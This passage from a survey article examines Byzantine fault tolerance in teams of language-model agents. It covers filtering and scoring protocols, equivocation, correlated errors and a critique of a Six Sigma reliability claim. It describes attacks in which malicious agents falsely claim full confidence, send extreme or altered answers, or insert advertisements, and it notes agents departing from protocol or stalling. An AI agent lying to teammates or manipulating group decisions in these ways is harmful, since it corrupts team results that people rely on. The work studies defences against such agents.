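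Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, measured correctness and agreement separately in much newer models, from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families, and found that neither implies the other. In one task, six agents estimated how many workers a company needed, and each held one relevant fact. The team's answer was the median of their estimates. When the agents explained their numbers to each other, the median was accurate in 164 of 240 runs, but the agents' estimates were within one worker of each other in only 100. In 72 runs, the median was accurate even though the agents didn't agree. When the agents exchanged only numbers, they agreed in 38 of 240 runs and were wrong in 37 of those. Nobody had asked the agents to agree, so these runs don't measure how well they could agree if asked.

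Formal guarantees also separate agreement from correctness. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) considers validators that sign the answers they endorse. It uses the classical argument about overlapping groups to prove that two conflicting answers can't both collect enough signatures to be accepted. But the theorem allows non-Byzantine validators to be mistaken, so the accepted answer can be wrong.

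### One round of filtering

Several researchers have responded to these problems by adding classical algorithms to teams of agents. Anand and Pappas use a filter from the theory of approximate agreement, in which honest processes move their numbers closer together each round. Each agent sorts the numbers it receives, discards the *f* lowest and the *f* highest, and chooses its next number using the rest.

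Take seven agents, two of them Byzantine. The five honest agents propose 18, 20, 23, 25 and 29. The Byzantine agents equivocate, telling some of the honest agents 1 and the others 49. For simplicity, each honest agent adopts the average of the numbers that survive the filter:

| | Agents told 1 | Agents told 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers received | 1, 1, 18, 20, 23, 25, 29 | 18, 20, 23, 25, 29, 49, 49 |
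| After discarding two at each end | 18, 20, 23 | 23, 25, 29 |
| Average with the filter | 20.3 | 25.7 |
| Average without the filter | 16.7 | 30.4 |

The honest agents' numbers start 11 apart. After one filtered round they are 5.3 apart, and further rounds bring them closer. Without the filter, they would be 13.7 apart after the first round, and the Byzantine agents could repeat the attack indefinitely.

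A Byzantine agent can get a number past the filter by proposing 19 or 27, but those numbers can't do much harm. At most two numbers are false, so any number that passes the filter equals an honest one or lies between two of them. The agents can still end up with a number that none of them started with, which Berdoz and colleagues would count as invalid.

The language model Llama 3.2 3B received the filtered list and chose the next number itself. Fifteen honest agents had to agree on an integer from 0 to 50 while a growing number of Byzantine agents pulled them toward both ends of the range. The runs had a fixed length and no vote, so a single agent could not stall a team that already agreed, but the experiment also doesn't test termination.

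With the filter, the honest agents agreed in all ten runs with two Byzantine agents and in all ten with four. Without it, they agreed in one of ten runs with two Byzantine agents and three of ten with four. With six Byzantine agents and no filter, the team never agreed, even when it had 20 or 30 rounds instead of 10.

In practice nobody knows how many agents are Byzantine, so Anand and Pappas also tested a filter that always discards six numbers at each end. Teams with zero, two and four Byzantine agents then agreed every time, whereas unfiltered teams with no Byzantine agents agreed only 60% of the time. Part of the benefit may therefore be unrelated to attackers, because a shorter list of similar numbers leaves honest agents less to disagree about.

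The filter kept working even when there were more Byzantine agents than the classical guarantee allows, which is seven when there are 15 honest agents. Anand and Pappas explain that beyond this bound some attack must succeed, but not every attack does. The attack they tested was easy to defend against because their Byzantine agents proposed extreme numbers, which are exactly what the filter removes. On a densely linked but incomplete network, the honest agents usually agreed without the filter as long as the classical conditions held, and adding it helped little.

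### Judging the answer instead of the sender

Answers such as functions or research reports can't be sorted from low to high as numbers can, so a filter has to rank them some other way, possibly by confidence.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, object that an agent's stated confidence is worthless if the agent may be lying. (They are a different group from Lee, Chang and colleagues, who designed GEMMAS.) In the concert-ticket example, if one malicious agent answers 456 and claims a confidence of 1.00, CP-WBFT prefers 456 to the honest agent's 476. Because the rule lets one correct agent prevail over six wrong ones, it also lets one liar prevail over six correct ones. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) makes the same criticism. The criticism applies directly only to stated confidence, but a classifier's score is also useless if a malicious agent's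 operator can falsify it before sending it.

In their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, the receiver does the scoring:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It receives its neighbors' answers, works through the problem again, and scores each of them.
3. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards up to *F* of the worst.
4. It reconsiders its answer in light of those that remain, and the next round begins.

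Suppose an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its six neighbors' answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With *F* = 3, it discards the three lowest-scoring answers. Because the agent assigns the scores itself, a Byzantine neighbor can't raise its score by claiming to be confident, only by sending an answer that looks right.

Lee and colleagues tested both methods on teams of seven, with one malicious agent in the first two rows of the table and three in the last. The malicious agents repeated an answer that a weak model had given to an unrelated question, and claimed full confidence in it. The table gives the share of questions for which most of the non-malicious agents ended up with the right answer, in a complete network:

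| Test | Strongest model | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o mini | 49% | 78% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 17% | 83% |
| HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition | GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 93% |

The last row shows how much a bad protocol can hurt a strong model's accuracy. Each of the four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem before the exchange. With CP-WBFT, their accuracy fell to 10% because they replaced their correct answers with the liars' confident ones.

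But 93% is also less than the 100% with which these agents started. A simple majority vote on the seven initial answers would have been right every time, since four of the seven were correct. The vote would also have needed only seven model calls per question, compared with 91 for Self-Anchored Consensus with six rounds. The exchange did help in some other experiments. On 500 mathematics problems with smaller models, for example, the strong agents in a complete network improved from 68% to 72% and the weak ones from 42% to 55%.

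The method's proof assumes a limit on the number of Byzantine neighbors and enough links between agents. Under these conditions, every answer that a reliable agent keeps has scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on how accurate the scores are. An agent that wrongly believes in its own answer may give correct answers low scores and discard them, which Lee and colleagues name as an important way for the method to fail. Their malicious agents gave answers unrelated to the question, and plausible wrong answers would probably be harder to reject.

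Self-Anchored Consensus therefore helps with ticket prices but not with arbitrary numbers. An agent in Berdoz and colleagues' game would have no basis for scoring the correctness of 17.

### Many judges and no leader

In some protocols, a leader agent proposes an answer and the others vote on it. If the leader is Byzantine, the vote fails and the team has to start again with another leader. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) proposes DecentLLMs, a system without leaders. Worker agents answer the question independently, and a separate group of evaluators gives each answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logic. The system combines the evaluators' scores and selects the highest-scoring answer.

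DecentLLMs combines the evaluators' scores using the geometric median rather than a plain average, which a few dishonest evaluators could distort. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores. With a single criterion, it is the ordinary median. If five evaluators give an answer 80, 82, 85, 0 and 0 points, the average is 49 but the median is 80.

On 100 difficult exam questions from MMLU-Pro, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times, compared with 64 for a protocol that requires two-thirds of the votes and 50 for one that requires a simple majority. Jo and Park estimated the last two figures without running the protocols. They ranked the workers' answers and assumed that the leader had proposed roughly the lowest-ranked one that could still win the vote. A typical leader would often propose a better answer, so DecentLLMs' real advantage is probably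 smaller. The speed comparison also assumes the worst case, with one Byzantine leader after another.

Jo and Park tested DecentLLMs on one question with eight honest evaluators, adding Byzantine evaluators one at a time. The Byzantine evaluators gave 100 points to a Byzantine worker's answer and zero to all the others. DecentLLMs chose a correct answer with up to six Byzantine evaluators, but with seven it chose the Byzantine worker's answer. Honest evaluators still outnumbered Byzantine ones eight to seven, but this was not enough because the honest evaluators' scores for the same answer differed widely.

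The geometric median withstood only one more Byzantine evaluator than a plain average of the published scores would have. With averaging, the best honest answer stays ahead with up to five Byzantine evaluators (54.6 to 52.4) and loses with six (50.7 to 55.8).

The quality of the honest scores matters more. In the same example, one wrong answer from an honest worker received 83.0 points, while a right one received only 55.6. The Byzantine worker was easier to spot because Jo and Park had created its answers by inserting advertisements and changing numbers. The evaluators also ran on much stronger models than the workers, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single evaluator might have answered the questions better than the whole system, but the experiments don't test this.

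### The missing attack

The Byzantine agents in these five sets of experiments never equivocated (sent different messages to different recipients). DecentLLMs uses reliable broadcast to prevent equivocation, but its simulated attackers never attempt it. Yet equivocation is the reason three generals cannot reach agreement when one of them is a traitor. Until researchers test it, there is little evidence for claims that agents meet or exceed the classical bound.

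A small change to the number game would test the effect of equivocation. Eight honest agents would play with two Byzantine ones, which is within the bound. In one set of runs, the Byzantine agents would propose 12 to everyone. In a second, they would propose 12 to four of the honest agents and 40 to the other four. A third set would repeat this attack with reliable broadcast, the classical defense, in place. Any drop in agreement among the honest agents from the first set to the second would measure the harm equivocation does, and any recovery in the third would measure how much the defense helps.

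## How far does the comparison with distributed computing hold?

The classical bounds and tests apply to a team of agents only if the team resembles a distributed system in the ways the theory requires. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that it does, and the paper's experiments support the comparison for speed and coordination. Fault tolerance also depends on what counts as a faulty agent, whether honest agents follow the protocol, and whether agents fail independently.

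### The case for the comparison

Mieczkowski and colleagues name four properties that teams of agents share with distributed systems:

- **Independence:** each agent has its own conversation record and sees only part of the team's work, much as a process has its own memory.
- **Communication:** agents share information by sending messages.
- **Concurrency:** several agents work at once, so they may act on outdated information or overwrite each other's work.
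- **Fallibility:** agents invent facts or stall, and processes crash or return corrupted data.

In one test of the comparison, teams of one to five agents wrote small software libraries. Each library had 20 functions, and the number that depended on earlier functions varied. All the agents in a team used the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

Amdahl's law limits how much faster *n* processors can finish a job than one processor. If a share *p* of the work can run in parallel, the greatest possible speedup is

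1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

For five agents, Amdahl's law gives a maximum speedup of 3.6 when 90% of the work can run in parallel, 1.7 when 50% can, and 1.2 when 20% can. The teams' speedups followed the same order and generally stayed below the limit, even on the most parallel tasks. Dependencies between tasks therefore limit the speedup of agents as they do that of processors. But the law applies to any division of labor, including cooks sharing a kitchen, so the fit is not evidence about how agents fail.

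The second experiment compared teams whose tasks were fixed in advance with teams whose agents chose their own:

| Median | Tasks fixed in advance | Agents choose |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup over one agent | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests along the way | 4 | 19 |
| Gap between the slowest and the average agent in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

Agents that chose their own tasks sent more messages and got in each other's way, and the typical team was slower than a single agent. But a slow agent delayed these teams less, because others could pick up unfinished work. Distributed computing theory predicts this trade-off between central and decentralized control. It also predicts that a central coordinator is a single point of failure, but the experiment couldn't test this because an ordinary program assigned the tasks before the run began, so the "centralized" teams had no coordinating agent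 that could fail.

Mieczkowski and colleagues injected no faults in either experiment and left fault tolerance to future work. Their measurements would also miss many natural failures. A task counted as complete when an agent reported that it was, with no independent check of the tests. When a run exceeded the limit on rounds, they repeated it up to twice and excluded it if it still didn't finish. All 91 retries were for teams that chose their own tasks, so the exclusions remove some of the clearest failures of liveness from the results.

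### Partly right answers

The classical theory counts each process as either correct or faulty, which can mislead when answers are partly right. Suppose three coding agents each write the invoice function. One gets the tax wrong, another the rounding, and another the negative quantities. All three count as faulty, so the theory's bounds give no guarantee. But a program that runs all three functions on every invoice and takes the majority total will still be right whenever an invoice triggers only one of the mistakes. To use the classical count here, researchers have to classify each agent as correct or faulty on each invoice, rather than once overall.

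Checking correctness can also take a lot of work. A program can check a database's history against a consistency model, but it can't check whether a research report is right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer to each. People still disagreed about many of them.

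A language model is a cheaper judge, but it may make the same mistakes as the agents it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers to grade other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. A fault-tolerance test with such a judge would miss the mistakes that the judge and the agents share.

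### Honest agents that break the protocol

In distributed computing, a correct process follows its protocol at every step, but a language-model agent may depart from its protocol without being malicious. Honest agents often failed to agree in Berdoz and colleagues' number game.

Occasional lapses by honest agents can add up to more faults than a protocol is designed to tolerate. Suppose seven honest agents run a ten-round protocol that tolerates two Byzantine members, and each agent has a 2% chance of breaking the rules in any round. Each agent then has an 82% chance of completing all ten rounds without a lapse, and in about 12% of runs, three or more agents break the rules at least once. Not every lapse would do damage, but the protocol's guarantee no longer covers those runs, even though nobody attacked the system.

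Developers can avoid much of this problem by having an ordinary program carry out the protocol while the agents supply only the content. A program can count votes, enforce deadlines and refuse a second vote from the same agent. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiments, a program stopped agents from claiming a task before the tasks it depended on were complete. But a program can't force an agent to consider the evidence before voting, or even to make progress. In one run, an agent reported for 13 rounds in a row that it was blocked, and a timeout triggered by silence would not have caught the failure.

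### How shared mistakes limit a majority

The classical bounds assume only that at most *f* components are faulty, whether or not the faults are independent. Independence matters when calculating how likely the number of faulty components is to stay within that limit.

Suppose each agent is right 90% of the time. A chain of three agents that must each get their part right then succeeds 72.9% of the time, as in the earlier example with tool faults. If all three instead answer the same question and a reliable program takes the majority, the answer is right when all three agents or exactly two of them are right:

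0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%.

Both calculations assume independent errors. Suppose instead that half of each agent's 10% error rate comes from a common cause, such as a misconception in the backbone model, which makes all agents wrong in the same 5% of cases. In the other 95%, the agents err independently at a rate of 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, so each is still right 90% of the time overall. A majority of three is then right in only 94.2% of cases.

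| Agents voting | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 95.0% |

Adding agents can't raise the last column above 95%, because all the agents are wrong in the same 5% of cases. In classical distributed computing terms, a single cause makes every agent faulty at once in those cases, so *f*, the number of faulty agents, equals the size of the team.

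A common cause sets this ceiling only if it makes each agent more likely to be wrong than right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves this for voters whose errors are independent once the common cause is known. If a confusing request raises every agent's error rate to 40%, the majority vote of a large group is still almost certain to be right. At 60%, adding agents makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

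Shared errors have the opposite effect on a chain. With the same common cause, the chain of three succeeds 80.8% of the time instead of 72.9%, because more of the mistakes fall in runs that would have failed anyway. The same correlation can therefore help one topology and harm another, so a team's reliability can't be predicted from its members' accuracy alone.

### What happened when people wrote 27 versions

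Engineers faced this problem long before language models in N-version programming, where several people write the same program independently and a voter takes the majority of the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether such programs fail independently.

Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After every version had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million random inputs. 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the versions had failed independently, two or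 more would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

The programmers had made some of the same mistakes without talking to each other. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the versions failed independently for this program, but they stressed that N-version programming might still be useful, though less reliable than the theory predicted. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

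*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs used the circle through three points where the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them, which can be smaller.

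Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 131, about a third as many. If the programs had made independent errors at the same individual failure rates, the average for three would have been less than one, so shared mistakes caused nearly all the failures that remained after voting.

### How often language models share mistakes

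Kim and colleagues measured shared mistakes across more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Identical mistakes are especially harmful in a vote because they can form a majority for a wrong answer, whereas different mistakes split the wrong votes.

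Kohli tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. (In the example with half the errors shared, it is 0.47.) A standard formula converts a correlation *r* among *n* voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For the nine models, this gives about 2.2. The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions, compared with about 94% predicted for independent judges and 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible answers to ambiguous questions, because the answer counted as correct was the one most people had chosen.

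Other tests support this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. Repeated answers from one model add even less. On questions that asked for rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.91 between the errors in two answers from the same small model, and 0.59 between the errors in answers from different models. Thirty answers from one model were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

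Using different backbone models for the agents therefore helps, but it doesn't make their errors independent. According to *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), most of the association between errors in a cooperative card game came from situations that were hard for every model, and mixing models removed only the rest. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) reports that communication can add to the problem, as agents in a chain or a debate often had more strongly correlated errors than agents answering separately.

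The correlation also depends on the task. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), the correlation between different models' scores was 0.38 to 0.50 on a route-planning problem but −0.45 to −0.20 on a problem about molecules. A developer who wants to rely on a vote has to measure the correlation on the kind of task the team will do.

### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that divides a task into small steps, runs each step several times on different models, and accepts the answer with the most support. The paper reports that this system can reduce errors to 3.4 per million steps, the manufacturing standard known as Six Sigma, using models with a 5% error rate.

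They justify the number of agents by treating wrong answers as crash faults, on the grounds that the errors aren't deliberate. This lets them use a bound of 2*f* + 1 instead of 3*f* + 1. But a crashed agent gives no answer. If agents could only crash, every answer that arrived would be correct, and *f* + 1 agents would be enough for a voter to receive one. An agent that gives a wrong answer adds a vote against the correct one, whether or not the error is deliberate.

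The number 2*f* + 1 can still be correct, for a different reason. If *f* agents are wrong, the other *f* + 1 outvote them. Each agent sends its answer to a single voter, so it can't give different answers to different recipients, and the agents don't have to reach agreement with each other. This works even if the *f* agents are malicious, as long as the voter is reliable and recognizes the correct answers as equivalent.

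The system's voter may not meet this condition. It groups answers by a numerical measure of how similar their meanings are, and then a language model picks the best answer from the largest group. In one of the paper's examples, the agents check an invoice for $47,832.15. An answer with two digits swapped could well fall in the same group as the right one, and a single model would then choose between them.

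#### What the claim owes to independence

The 2*f* + 1 rule gives the number of wrong answers a vote can tolerate, but not how often that number will be exceeded. With 13 agents, the vote can tolerate six wrong answers. If each agent errs 5% of the time, independently of the others, seven or more will be wrong about once in a million steps.

Patel and colleagues write that their error rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which assumes independence. The formula gives 1.0 error per million for 13 agents and 33 for nine, but they report 3.4 and 80. They give no count of tested steps or observed errors, so the figure of 3.4 per million seems to be calculated rather than measured. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this would take about 880,000 independently checked steps, even if none contained an error. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility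 of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue more generally that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

The paper's formula for correlated errors adds the correlation times the individual error rate to what remains of the independent error. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. With an individual error rate of 0.05, the correlated term alone is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million, which is more than a thousand times the claimed rate. That would still be about a twelfth of a single model's 50,000.

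They nevertheless conclude that the system can tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99. This is an algebraic mistake, because their expression equals one minus the correct limit. For 13 agents, the correct limit is about 0.00005. With the 11 agents in their example, the system would miss the target even if errors were independent. The correlation is also likely to exceed 0.08 in practice, because the experiments used only three models, which means at least five of 13 answers must come from the same one.

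Finally, the system starts with five agents, not 13, and adds more only if fewer than three of the five agree. According to the binomial formula, three or more of the first five are wrong in about 1,160 of every million steps. If three of those wrong answers match, the system accepts the mistake without asking more agents.
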